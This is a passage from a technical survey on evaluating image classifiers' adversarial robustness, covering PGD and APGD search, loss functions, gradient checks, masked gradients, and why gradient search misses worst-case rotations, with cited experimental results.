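Once A(x, δ) is differentiable and δ has a limit, the evaluator can run the search. The pseudocode below is for a model without randomness and a separate limit sᵢ on each parameter. It searches over rescaled parameters u, which all run from −1 to 1.

```
function attack(x, y, s, α, steps, restarts):
    if f(x) ≠ y: return x                  # already wrong
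    for r = 1 to restarts:
        u ← random point, every uᵢ between −1 and 1
        for k = 1 to steps + 1:
            x′ ← A(x, s · u)
            if f(x′) ≠ y: return x′         # keep any success
            u ← clip(u + α · sign(∇u L(f(x′), y)), −1, 1)
    return "nothing found"
```

### The loss

Most attacks use cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If zᵢ is the raw score of class i, the gradient is

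∇L = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes

When the network is very confident, p_y is almost 1 and every other pᵢ is almost 0, so the whole gradient shrinks. If the correct class's raw score leads by 20, each other pᵢ is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ or less, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds p_y to exactly 1. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 model for which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the raw scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made PGD much more effective.

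Their remedy is a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Scores of 10 for the correct class and 4 and 2 for its closest rivals give a loss of −6/8 = −0.75, and so do scores of 1,000, 400 and 200. A targeted version pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class, and the attacker runs it for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the clean image. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.5% accuracy under attack when the search used cross-entropy and 0.0% when it used the targeted loss. Both losses depend only on the classifier's scores, so they work the same way for snow, rotation and pixel noise.

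### The starting point and the units

A random start avoids points such as zero rotation, where the derivative of an interpolated image jumps. The clean image should still count as a candidate, because a random change sometimes helps the model. In one test by Kaufmann and colleagues, a small vision transformer classified 78.5% of clean images correctly and 78.6% of images with random snow.

Parameters in different units need rescaling. Suppose the limits are 30° for a rotation and 3 pixels for a shift. With sign steps of size 0.3, the shift can go from zero to its limit in 10 steps, but the angle needs 100. Steps proportional to the raw gradient depend even more on the units. Switching the angle from degrees to radians multiplies the derivative by 57.3, and each unit of δ then turns the image 57.3 times as far, so the same α produces a turn about 3,300 times as large.

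Writing δᵢ = sᵢuᵢ, where sᵢ is the parameter's limit, removes the problem. By the chain rule, ∂L/∂uᵢ = sᵢ · ∂L/∂δᵢ, and a step of 0.1 in uᵢ changes any parameter by a tenth of its limit. With limits of π for hue and 0.2 for brightness, that is 18° of hue and 0.02 of brightness. These steps may still affect the loss by different amounts, so a few step sizes are worth trying for each parameter.

Published settings also depend on the pixel scale. The example command in *advex-uar*, the code for the earlier version of ImageNet-UA, uses steps of 1 and a budget of 16 because that code measures pixels from 0 to 255. In code that scales pixels from 0 to 1, a step of 1 would move every pixel to its limit immediately.

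### Step size and number of steps

Steps that are too large jump over peaks in the loss, and steps that are too small may never reach the limit. Kaufmann and colleagues chose their step sizes after extensive sweeps. The last two columns of this table follow from their settings for the eight main attacks.

| Attack | Steps × size | Medium budget | Steps from zero to the limit | Greatest total movement ÷ budget |
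|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 100 × 1 | 5 (L2) | 5 | 20 |
| JPEG | 80 × 0.0024 | 3/255 (L∞) | 5 | 16 |
| Glitch | 90 × 0.005 | 0.05 (L∞) | 10 | 9 |
| Wood | 80 × 0.005 | 0.05 (L∞) | 10 | 8 |
| Gabor | 100 × 0.0025 | 0.04 (L∞) | 16 | 6.3 |
| Kaleidoscope | 90 × 0.005 | 0.1 (L∞) | 20 | 4.5 |
| Elastic | 100 × 0.003 | 0.25 (L2) | 84 | 1.2 |
| Snow | 100 × 0.1 | 15 (L2) | 150 | 0.67 |

The L2 rows apply if the search scales the gradient to length one before each step, as in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026). The search can easily move far enough to cross Glitch's range and turn back. If Glitch's budget is a fraction of the image width, each step shifts a colour channel by about 1.1 pixels, so the search recalculates the slope roughly once per pixel.

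For snow, however, a hundred steps of 0.1 can move the flake brightnesses by at most 10, so a search that starts from zero cannot use the whole medium budget of 15, let alone the high budget of 25. Random starting values may cover some of the distance, and the attack reduced an ordinary ResNet-50 to 0.1% accuracy with these settings. The search may still be too short for harder targets, such as the noise-trained ConvNeXt, which kept 30.2% accuracy. Running 200 steps on that model would test this.

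### Restarts and saved successes

A search with a fixed step size often leaves a region where it had succeeded. In *Attention Hijacking* (2026), which attacks models that process both images and text, the loss with a fixed step size began to swing widely after 100 to 200 steps, and the attack alternated between success and failure. The evaluator should therefore save any misclassified image as soon as it appears.

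Saving only the image with the highest loss can miss a successful attack, because a correctly classified image can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. For example, if the correct class has a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes have 0.30 each, the prediction is right and the cross-entropy is 0.92. If the correct class has 0.45 and one wrong class has 0.55, the prediction is wrong but the cross-entropy is 0.80.

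Restarts repeat the search from new random values, and an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly after all of them. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses three restarts per image this way. Attacks with a random layout, such as snow, can be restarted in two ways. Restarting with new initial brightnesses for the same snowflakes searches the same perturbation set again, while restarting with new flake positions enlarges the set. The resulting scores measure robustness to different sets of perturbations, so they need to be reported separately.

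Restarts can still matter despite the small spread between random seeds mentioned earlier (0.1 points for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.04 for one trained against L2 noise). Suppose 10,000 of 50,000 test images each survive any given run with probability one half, and the other 40,000 always fail. Every run then gives about 10% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, yet just 0.6% of the images survive all five runs. Kaufmann and colleagues' seed test can't rule out this pattern because it compares averages. Counting the images that survive every seed would show whether the pattern occurs.

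### Adaptive steps: APGD and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD, or APGD, so that nobody has to choose a step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, which is the full width of the allowed range, and reduces it when progress slows. Each update also keeps some of the previous movement:

v = Π(δₖ + η · d)

δₖ₊₁ = Π(δₖ + 0.75 · (v − δₖ) + 0.25 · (δₖ − δₖ₋₁))

where η is the current step size, d is the gradient direction and Π is the projection. With a budget of 100 steps, the algorithm reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the updates since the last review raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since the last review and the step size was left alone then. After halving, it returns to the best point so far.

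Across 43 models trained to resist L∞ noise, the best standard setting of PGD with cross-entropy reduced average accuracy to 54.8%, and APGD reduced it to 54.0%. With the DLR loss, PGD reduced it to 50.5% and APGD to 48.5%. On average, changing the loss helped more than adapting the step size, although some models were extreme exceptions.

AutoAttack combines APGD on cross-entropy, APGD on the targeted loss, and two attacks of other kinds. Croce and Hein tested it on 49 published models that use no randomness and measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. For the exception, the original evaluation reached 52.81% accuracy with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. AutoAttack reached 52.84% with far less computation, which shows that a varied set of losses and methods can replace a great many restarts.

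AutoAttack is still a standard test for pixel noise, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) relies on both APGD, one of its components, and RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. Only APGD transfers directly to non-Lp attacks, because it needs only a gradient, a projection and a limit, whereas the other components, FAB and Square Attack, work on the pixels themselves. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) already formulates APGD for a general perturbation δ and a general allowed set, though its inputs are radio measurements rather than images.

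No attack from 2025 or 2026 seems to adapt its steps for non-Lp image parameters. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) shrinks the steps of sign-based attacks over time, and *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) replaces the sign with a separate step for each coordinate, based on its past gradients. The second method would suit parameters with unequal effects, but both papers deal with pixel noise. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025), which alters images through a diffusion model, uses fixed settings of ten steps of 0.04 and a scale of 0.4. Using APGD on snow or glitch parameters would take little new code. The evaluator would replace the image with δ and rescale parameters that have different limits.

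### Checking the gradient

Before any long run, the evaluator should compare the gradient from automatic differentiation with a finite difference:

∂L/∂δᵢ ≈ ( L(δᵢ + h) − L(δᵢ − h) ) / 2h

In the previous section's glitch example, a pixel of 0.9 with a left neighbour of 0.3 and a shift of 0.4 had a derivative of −0.6. Interpolation gives 0.654 at a shift of 0.41 and 0.666 at 0.39, so the finite difference is −0.012/0.02 = −0.6, which matches the derivative.

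The kind of mismatch usually indicates the cause. A zero gradient where the difference is nonzero means some operation has blocked the gradient. The opposite sign suggests a reversed shift or a loss that the code minimises by mistake. A constant factor of 57.3 means the code mixes degrees with radians, and a factor of 112 on a 224-pixel image means it mixes pixels with coordinates from −1 to 1.

When there are thousands of parameters, the evaluator can move them all at once along a random direction v and compare the change in loss with the dot product ∇L · v. This takes two forward passes. Double precision helps, since subtracting two nearly equal losses magnifies rounding errors. Surrogate gradients for rounding differ from finite differences by design, so the test should use the smooth approximation in both passes when checking them.

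Agreement shows that the code computes the derivative correctly, but the derivative may still be useless to PGD. If the glitch program rounded each shift to a whole pixel, both numbers would be zero at a small h and the test would pass. Repeating the test with h = 0.5 compares shifts of −0.1 and 0.9, which round to 0 and 1, and gives −0.6. If the difference is large at a wide spacing but the gradient is zero, the parameter does affect the image, but PGD has no gradient to follow.

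### More steps, larger budgets and the DINOv2 case

Doubling the number of steps should leave accuracy nearly unchanged. A clear fall means the original search stopped too early. If accuracy stays the same, the search may have converged, or the step may be so large that the search bounces between the same few points. The test therefore also needs a run with a smaller step. Plots of the loss are weaker evidence. Durgule found that Fashion-MNIST models with substantially different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients. The number of steps before the first error separated the models better.

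A larger budget can only add images to the perturbation set, so the true worst-case accuracy cannot rise. If measured accuracy rises, the search has failed. This holds for snow only if the flakes stay in the same places at every budget. A curve that barely falls is also suspicious, as Kaufmann and colleagues' tests of DINOv2 show. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the large version of DINOv2 and of a ResNet-50 trained against L∞ noise, both under L∞ attacks on ImageNet.

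| Model and attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, fixed-step PGD | 16.7 | 15.3 | 14.4 |
| DINOv2, APGD with cross-entropy | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| DINOv2, targeted APGD added | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, fixed-step PGD | 46.8 | 38.9 | 23.9 |
| ResNet-50, APGD with cross-entropy | 46.2 | 37.9 | 22.6 |
| ResNet-50, targeted APGD added | 43.6 | 33.8 | 18.4 |

Quadrupling the budget lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by almost 23 points under plain PGD but lowered DINOv2's by only 2.3. The budget check alone would have been enough to suggest a problem with the attack. APGD with the same loss then removed nearly all of DINOv2's apparent robustness, so the problem was mainly in how PGD updated its search, although the test does not separate the effect of the step size from those of momentum and the other changes. The loss also mattered on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where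 DINOv2's accuracy at 4/255 was 39.7% under PGD, 17.3% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.0% with targeted losses added.

DINOv2 also leads the ImageNet-UA ranking for non-Lp attacks, with an average accuracy of 27.7% across the eight main attacks, ahead of a noise-trained vision transformer at 25.8%. Those attacks all used plain PGD, and Kaufmann and colleagues do not report rerunning them with APGD, so it is only an inference that some of DINOv2's lead comes from the same failed search. The JPEG result is the most suspect. The JPEG attack adds small changes to cosine coefficients, much as an L∞ attack does to pixels, and DINOv2's score of 14.3% is close to its misleading 15.3%. If a better search cut the JPEG score alone to zero, DINOv2's average would fall to 25.9%, only 0.1 points ahead. The noise-trained transformer's scores might also fall under a better search, though the noise-trained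 ResNet-50 lost only about five points at 4/255. DINOv2's first place is provisional until someone reruns the attacks with adaptive steps and targeted losses.

### Optimised against unoptimised attacks

The control run with random parameters, used earlier to interpret scores, also tests the search. The following accuracies, in percent, are for a standard ResNet-50 and come from Kaufmann and colleagues' figures. The last column is the share of the total drop in accuracy that came from the search.

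| Attack | Unoptimised | Optimised | Share from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 74.8 | 0.1 | 99% |
| JPEG | 74.3 | 0.0 | 99% |
| Pixel | 74.1 | 0.3 | 99% |
| Elastic | 62.8 | 4.4 | 82% |
| Glitch | 55.8 | 0.4 | 74% |
| Wood | 55.7 | 6.3 | 72% |
| Gabor | 47.7 | 0.9 | 63% |
| Kaleidoscope | 6.3 | 0.0 | 8% |

The shares are approximate because the two columns come from separate tests, with clean accuracies of 75.2% and 76.1%. The weaker results quoted earlier for optimised snow and kaleidoscope, 3.1% and 4.3%, come from a test on 1,000 images. If an optimised snow attack left accuracy near 75%, the search would obviously be broken, but a broken kaleidoscope search could go unnoticed on this model because random polygons already fool it on nearly every image.

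That is partly specific to the ResNet-50. The more modern ConvNeXt-V2-tiny kept 60.7% accuracy under random polygons and 3.5% under optimised ones, so the search caused nearly three quarters of its accuracy loss. The comparison therefore has to be repeated for each model. The best model for testing a search is one that stays mostly accurate under the random version of the attack.

### Masked gradients

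A model has masked gradients if its gradients exist but do not lead the search to the adversarial examples near an image. Athalye and colleagues distinguish gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that vary because the model is random, and gradients that vanish or explode in a very deep computation. They also list five warning signs, and *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) checked one defended model for all five. The checks used pixel noise with a limit of 8/255 unless the table gives a different limit.

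| Check | Warning sign | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| One step against 40 | One step does more damage | 76.8% accuracy after one step, 44.8% after 40 |
| Examples made on another model | They do more damage than the model's own gradient | 70.1% against 44.8% |
| Practically unlimited budget | Accuracy stays above zero | 0% |
| 100,000 random samples | They break images that PGD missed | None broken |
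| Budgets of 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 | Accuracy hardly falls | 44.8%, 26.6%, 14.7%, 8.1% |

In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a momentum version of PGD failed against a ResNet-20 model, which kept 16% accuracy even at a limit of 255/255, where the attacker can replace the whole picture. APGD with cross-entropy also suffered from masking there, so an adaptive step size does not fix a bad loss. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes fully differentiable models that kept 80% to 90% accuracy under standard PGD but could still be broken completely.

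Most of these checks carry over to non-Lp attacks with δ in place of pixel noise. In Kaufmann and colleagues' test on 1,000 images, a ResNet-50's accuracy averaged 56.4% under unoptimised attacks, 43.2% under attacks optimised on a vision transformer and 13.2% under attacks optimised on the ResNet-50 itself, which is the order expected if the optimiser works. The unlimited-budget check needs more care because enough brightness turns any picture white, but a photograph rotated by any angle still shows its object, and a good model may recognise it.

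If an attack fails even on an ordinary undefended network, the likely cause is its code or its parameters. If it works on ordinary networks and only one model resists every attack, that model's gradients may be unreliable.

### Averaging over random transformations

With a random defence such as BaRT, the gradient changes every time the attacker computes it. The standard response, expectation over transformation, is to attack the average:

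maximise E[ L(f(t(A(x, δ))), y) ] over the allowed δ

where t is the random transformation and E is the average over its possible draws. At each step, the attacker draws several transformations and averages their gradients. *DRIFT* (2025) uses 5 draws per step, and Croce and Hein use 20.

Averaging the gradient over several draws divides the standard deviation of its noise by the square root of the number of draws. If a parameter's true gradient is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, one draw gives the correct sign about 58% of the time, and the average of 25 draws gives it about 84% of the time. With sign steps, each wrong sign moves the parameter a full step in the wrong direction.

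Plain averaging can still be far too weak. Sitawarin and colleagues built a defence from differentiable random transformations that classified 89.0% of clean images correctly on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 70.8% under the standard averaging attack and to 6.3% under their own. The stronger attack averaged the raw scores before computing the loss, used the margin between the correct class and its closest rival, gave more weight to gradients through the network's skip connections, and combined several momentum terms. Momentum alone reduced accuracy to 23%, and the other changes without it reduced accuracy to 51%. The full attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off.

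AutoAttack left the same defence with 85.5% accuracy, even with ten random draws per step. One reason is that its attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, which may be a lucky draw if the model is randomised. The early return in the pseudocode above has the same flaw. Against a randomised model, the search should run to the end and choose the image with the highest average loss, and accuracy should then be measured on fresh draws.

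If an attack uses a random layout, such as the positions of snowflakes, and the attacker knows that layout, averaging is unnecessary because a fixed layout gives an exact gradient. Computing the gradient twice at the same δ is a quick way to check for unwanted randomness. If the model should be deterministic and the two results differ by more than rounding error, the program is probably redrawing the layout between steps or has left a random training feature on.

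## Why gradient search misses the worst rotations

Gradient search can miss most of the failures that rotations cause, even with the better loss and adaptive steps that were enough to expose DINOv2's weakness to pixel noise. Engstrom and colleagues found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 62.7% accuracy when PGD chose the rotation and shift, but only 2.8% when a program tried 775 evenly spaced combinations and used the worst one.

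### 200 gradient steps against ten random tries

The attacker in these tests could rotate an image by up to 30° in either direction and shift it by roughly 10% of its size along each axis. That is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for ImageNet images 299 pixels wide. The gradient search started from random parameters and took 200 PGD steps, each 1% of the parameter range. Worst-of-10 tried ten random settings and kept the most damaging one. The grid combined 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, for 775 points in total.

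The table gives accuracy in percent. The "one random try" column comes from a separate test of the same networks.

| Dataset and training | Clean | One random try | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, against L∞ noise | 98.7 | 88.0 | 81.2 | 51.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
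| CIFAR-10, against L∞ noise | 80.2 | 58.3 | 33.2 | 19.4 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 90.9 | 85.9 | 79.9 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 66.0 | 68.6 | 66.1 | 50.6 | 32.9 |

Ten random tries beat the gradient search in every row, in a small fraction of the time. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, 200 gradient steps take as long as 600 random tries. The full grid takes only slightly longer.

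On the ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the gradient steps lowered accuracy by almost nothing. The search started from a random rotation and shift, which alone lowered accuracy as much as the finished search did. On the ImageNet network trained with random rotations, accuracy was slightly higher after the attack than on clean images. That network classifies randomly rotated images better than upright ones, and the search did little more than cancel this advantage.

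The CIFAR-10 network trained against noise is an exception. Gradient search lowered its accuracy 25 points further than the single random try did. Every CIFAR-10 network was tested with the same three-parameter transformation, so this difference must come from the networks. Training against noise tends to make a network's loss vary more smoothly with the pixels, which would give PGD a more useful slope to follow. The MNIST networks do not fit this explanation, though, because the search gained 14 points on the ordinary network and only 7 on the noise-trained one.

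An attacker also has to search the angle and the shifts together. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a grid search over shifts alone reduced accuracy to 66.2%, one over angles alone reduced it to 24.7%, and one over both reduced it to 2.8%. The network classifies many images correctly under every allowed rotation alone and every allowed shift alone, but misclassifies them under some combination of the two.

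### Low hills and scattered failures

To find out why PGD failed, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of a few random images against the rotation angle and the horizontal shift. The surfaces had many separate peaks, most of them low, and a search that stops on a low peak usually leaves the predicted label unchanged. MNIST images had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient is close to zero and gives the search no useful direction.

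The failures are also scattered. For 50 random ImageNet images, the angles at which the classifier went wrong did not form one continuous interval per image. A network might misclassify a picture at 8° and 14° but get it right at 11°, so the safety of one small rotation is little evidence that a slightly larger or smaller one is safe.

Some images are misclassified under almost every transformation and others under almost none. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a random transformation causes an error 39% of the time. If that rate were the same for every image, ten random tries would leave only 0.61¹⁰, or 0.7%, of images correctly classified. The actual figure was 20.1%, so a sizeable group of images must fail under only a few transformations. If an image fails under 1% of transformations, ten random tries will miss all of them about 90% of the time, so worst-of-10 is a poor substitute for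 grid search even though it beats PGD.

### A second set of experiments and a finer grid

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) ran the same comparison on new networks in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, again limiting rotations to 30° and shifts to 3 pixels. The table shows the percent accuracy of networks they trained on a mix of clean images and images rotated and shifted by gradient search. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

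| Dataset | Clean | Gradient search | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.3 | 95.3 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 88.8 | 64.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1 | 65.0 | 33.4 |

These results agree with the earlier ones, but they probably exaggerate how poorly gradient search performs. The networks had been trained against the same kind of search that was then used to attack them, so they may have learned to resist that search in particular. The search may also have been very short. For training, Yang and colleagues used five steps of 0.3° and 0.03 pixels, the same step sizes as the earlier work. If they attacked with the same settings, the search could turn an image by at most 1.5° and shift it by at most 0.15 pixels from its random start. The 200-step search does not have this problem, because 200 steps of 0.3° cover the whole 60° range.

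They also checked whether 775 points were enough by testing a grid of 7,500, with 75 angles and ten shifts along each axis. This narrowed the gap between neighbouring angles from 2° to about 0.8°. The finer grid lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points across nine networks, with one CIFAR-10 network going from 68.1% to 65.7%. The coarse grid therefore overestimates robustness slightly, but by far less than gradient search does.

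Gradient search was too weak to measure robustness, but it was more useful for producing training images. In plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, gradient-chosen rotations gave 69.7% accuracy on the grid, slightly less than the 71.2% from worst-of-10. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty for raw scores that change under the transformation, gradient search did better, with 77.8% against 75.9% for worst-of-10.

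### Landing an aircraft by camera

Both of those studies used plain PGD, so a modern gradient attack might do better. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested APGD, the adaptive search from the previous section, on a system for landing aircraft. A neural network, YOLOv8-Pose, finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image, and a geometric solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. The attacker tries to maximise the distance between the estimated and true positions, and an error above 1,000 metres counts as a failure.

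The gradient attack used BPnP, a differentiable solver, in place of the usual one, which has no derivatives. The attacker could change either the roll of the camera alone or both the roll and the contrast of the image. The experiment covered 100 images, with limits on the roll ranging from 2° to 30°.

APGD did no better than random sampling when it searched roll alone, and worse when it searched roll and contrast together. With roll limited to 10° and contrast factors to between 0.7 and 1.4, APGD's median position error levelled off at about 500 metres. GeoRobust, a gradient-free search based on the DIRECT algorithm, passed 1,000 metres within two seconds per image.

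The test measured how much roll an attack needed before fewer than 10% of images stayed within the error limit. For images taken less than 2,600 metres from the runway, GeoRobust needed about 15°. Over most distances, APGD had still not reached that failure rate at 45°, the largest angle tested. An engineer who relied on APGD in a safety assessment would have greatly overestimated the system's tolerance to roll.

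A faulty differentiable solver could also have caused APGD's failure, so the researchers compared the differentiable solver, BPnP, with the usual one on 1,000 images. Both had a median error of 2.2% of the distance when given the true corner positions. With the network's predicted corners, the median error was 5.9% for the usual solver and 6.8% for BPnP. They concluded that APGD failed because of the shape of the loss surface, not the solver.

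That check is reassuring but incomplete, because it compares the solvers' outputs and not their gradients. BPnP's mean error on predicted corners was 58.6%, far above its median, so it does badly on a few images where the network places the corners poorly. An attacker is trying to create such images. A flat region in the loss surface may also have contributed. If the network misses the runway altogether, Theau and Ducoffe assign a fixed error of 5,000 metres. The gradient is zero throughout that region, and the slope outside it gives no sign of the jump in error, so APGD cannot follow a gradient there, though random sampling can land there by luck. This would be a different problem with the loss surface from having many local maxima.

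### Why few parameters make a gradient less useful

Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the hills in the loss are such an obstacle because there are so few parameters. With one parameter, the search can only increase or decrease its value, so it gets stuck wherever the loss falls in both directions. Each further parameter adds new directions, and the search stops inside the allowed set only where none of them increases the loss.

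A small example shows how one extra parameter can free a search. Suppose the loss f(θ) has a low peak of 1 at θ = 1, a high peak of 2 at θ = −1 and a valley between them. A search that starts near θ = 1 stays there. Now add a parameter s between 0 and 1, so that the loss is

L(θ, s) = (1 − s) · f(θ) + s · (2.5 − θ)

At the low peak, with s = 0, the derivative with respect to s is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the search increases s. Once s reaches 1, only the second term remains, and its slope moves θ steadily down to −1. The search therefore reaches a loss of 3.5 without crossing the valley.

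By a crude estimate, such escapes multiply quickly as parameters are added. Suppose that at a point where every slope is zero, the surface is equally likely to curve up or down along each axis, independently of the others. With three parameters, one such point in eight would be a local maximum. With 30, it would be about one in a billion. Real loss surfaces are not this random, and a search can also get stuck against the limits, but a search over many parameters clearly has fewer places to get stuck.

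#### How far the slope of a rotated image reaches

A second difficulty is that a bilinear slope holds for at most one pixel of movement, as described in the section on rotation. Content 100 pixels from the centre moves that far in 0.57° of rotation, so the gradient there is informative over only about 1% of the 60° range. These figures are calculated and have not been tested experimentally.

How far an image can rotate before the gradient becomes unreliable depends on the pixel's position and the image content. Ten pixels from the centre, a rotation of 5.7° moves a point by one pixel, while at the corner of a CIFAR-10 image 2.6° is enough. Across a smooth patch of shading, neighbouring slopes are similar, so one slope is a fair guide to the next several pixels. The half-degree estimate applies to edges and fine texture, where slopes can reverse from one pixel to the next.

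If this were the main cause, gradient search should do much better on small images than on large ones. The results only partly support this: gradient search gained 14 points over a random try on ordinary MNIST, whose images are 28 pixels wide, but nothing on ordinary CIFAR-10, whose images are 32. A direct test would be to blur the image during the search, so that each slope holds over a wider range of angles, and then score the resulting angles on the sharp image.

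### The opposite result on ImageNet-UA

On the ImageNet-UA attacks, gradient search is far more effective than random search. In the comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues from the first section, gradient search left accuracy at 7.2%, compared with 74.1% for 1,000 random tries per image.

These two numbers are hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't name a model. It can't be the standard ResNet-50, because that model's average accuracy was already 56.4% with a single random setting per attack, and keeping the worst of 1,000 settings can only lower it. Of the four models in the single-setting test, only ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, at 74.7%, started high enough. But it scored 9.8% under gradient search, not 7.2%, and trying 1,000 settings would probably have lowered its accuracy by more than 0.6 points. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 7.4% on the smaller version of the benchmark, so the comparison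 may describe a similar network.

The direction of the result is still reliable, because the previous section's comparisons of optimised and unoptimised attacks on named models show the same direction. The exact size of the gap, 67 points, is less reliable.

### Counting parameters

The two results are consistent when we account for the number of parameters in each attack. A rotation with two shifts has three parameters, while the Elastic attack in ImageNet-UA has 100,352 and the JPEG attack has about 75,000.

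Random search gets worse quickly as parameters are added, even on a very simple loss surface. Suppose the loss is a sloping plane that depends equally on n parameters, each limited to the range from −ε to ε. The gradient leads straight to the best corner, where every parameter contributes its full amount. In a random setting, some parameters raise the loss and others lower it, so their contributions largely cancel. For large n, the best of 1,000 random settings achieves about 1.87/√n of the maximum gain.

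| Parameters | Share of the gradient's gain that the best of 1,000 random settings reaches |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 99% |
| 3 | about 90% |
| 100 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 1.9% |

With three parameters, a perfect gradient search could beat 1,000 random tries by only a tenth, and a real one can easily lose more than that by getting stuck at a local maximum. Random search is hopeless with 10,000 parameters, so gradient search does better there even if it stops at a mediocre local maximum.

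Measurements with few and with many parameters agree with this picture. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that random search and grid search both left an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 58% accuracy when the only parameter was an angle. With four parameters, for rotation, scaling and two shifts, random search left 49% and grid search 46%. *GRAPE* (2026) describes a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. On CIFAR-10 images with about 1,000 adjustable values, random search needed about 3,200 queries on average, 9.4 times as many as this attack.

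### Cases in between

The evidence for attacks with one or two parameters is more mixed than the rotation results alone suggest, because gradients sometimes help. *TSS* (2020) compares PGD with an adaptive random search on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. For a combination of rotation and brightness, accuracy was 57.8% under PGD and 66.0% under random search with ten starting points, and 56.8% and 57.8% with 100. For another combination that included rotation and brightness, accuracy was 36.0% under PGD and 36.4% under random search with ten starts, and 34.6% and 29.6% with 100. The extra starts lowered accuracy by 7 or 8 points for random search but by only about one for PGD, as one would expect if most of PGD's starts reach the same few local maxima of the loss.

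Changing brightness alone is a useful test because it involves no interpolation. It adds the same constant to every pixel until the pixel clips, so any local maxima in the loss come from the network. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) describes a tool that tries 200 brightness values per image, and reports that it found up to 64.8 times as many failures as PGD. This figure overstates the case against gradients because it counts failing brightness values, averaged over ten images, and an attacker needs only one per image. It is more telling that the failing values followed no obvious pattern, even though the transformation only adds a constant. Strong smoothing, by contrast, tended to cause errors at every setting above some threshold.

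The contrast results support the same conclusion. Contrast is also a plain multiplication until pixels clip, yet adding it to camera roll left APGD further behind random sampling. Since the second parameter gave APGD no advantage here, any benefit from having more parameters does not begin at two.

The component-wise PGD of Hsiung and colleagues beat a grid search over the strengths of several transformations, but its results on hue are weak evidence that the slope is informative in this one dimension. Its steps are 45°, so from any random start it can reach only eight or nine different hues, and it stops at the first one that works. In effect, it searches a coarse grid and uses the gradient only to choose which neighbour to try next.

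Glitch, with 30 parameters in the earlier ten-bar example, lies between the extremes. Its slopes are useful over no greater a range than a rotation's, yet optimising the shifts removed nearly all the accuracy that a ResNet-50 kept under random glitches. This suggests short-range slopes hinder the search much less when it can adjust dozens of parameters. However, a test against 1,000 random glitches would be needed to show that the gradient, and not just the number of attempts, made the difference.

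No experiment has yet varied the number of parameters while keeping everything else the same. The Klotski attack, which shifts blocks of the image separately, would make this easy. An evaluator could cut the image into 1, 4, 16 and 64 blocks, which gives 2, 8, 32 and 128 parameters, and compare PGD with random search at equal computing time. The point where PGD overtakes random search would show roughly how many parameters an attack needs before its gradient is worth following.

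The total number of parameters can also be misleading when an attack mixes different kinds. Adding pixel noise to a rotation adds thousands of parameters, but the loss can still have many local maxima as the angle varies. When Engstrom and colleagues combined the two, they used PGD for the noise and chose the angle and shifts by random sampling or from the grid. The damage from the two attacks was roughly additive.

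## Searching without gradients and bounding the worst case

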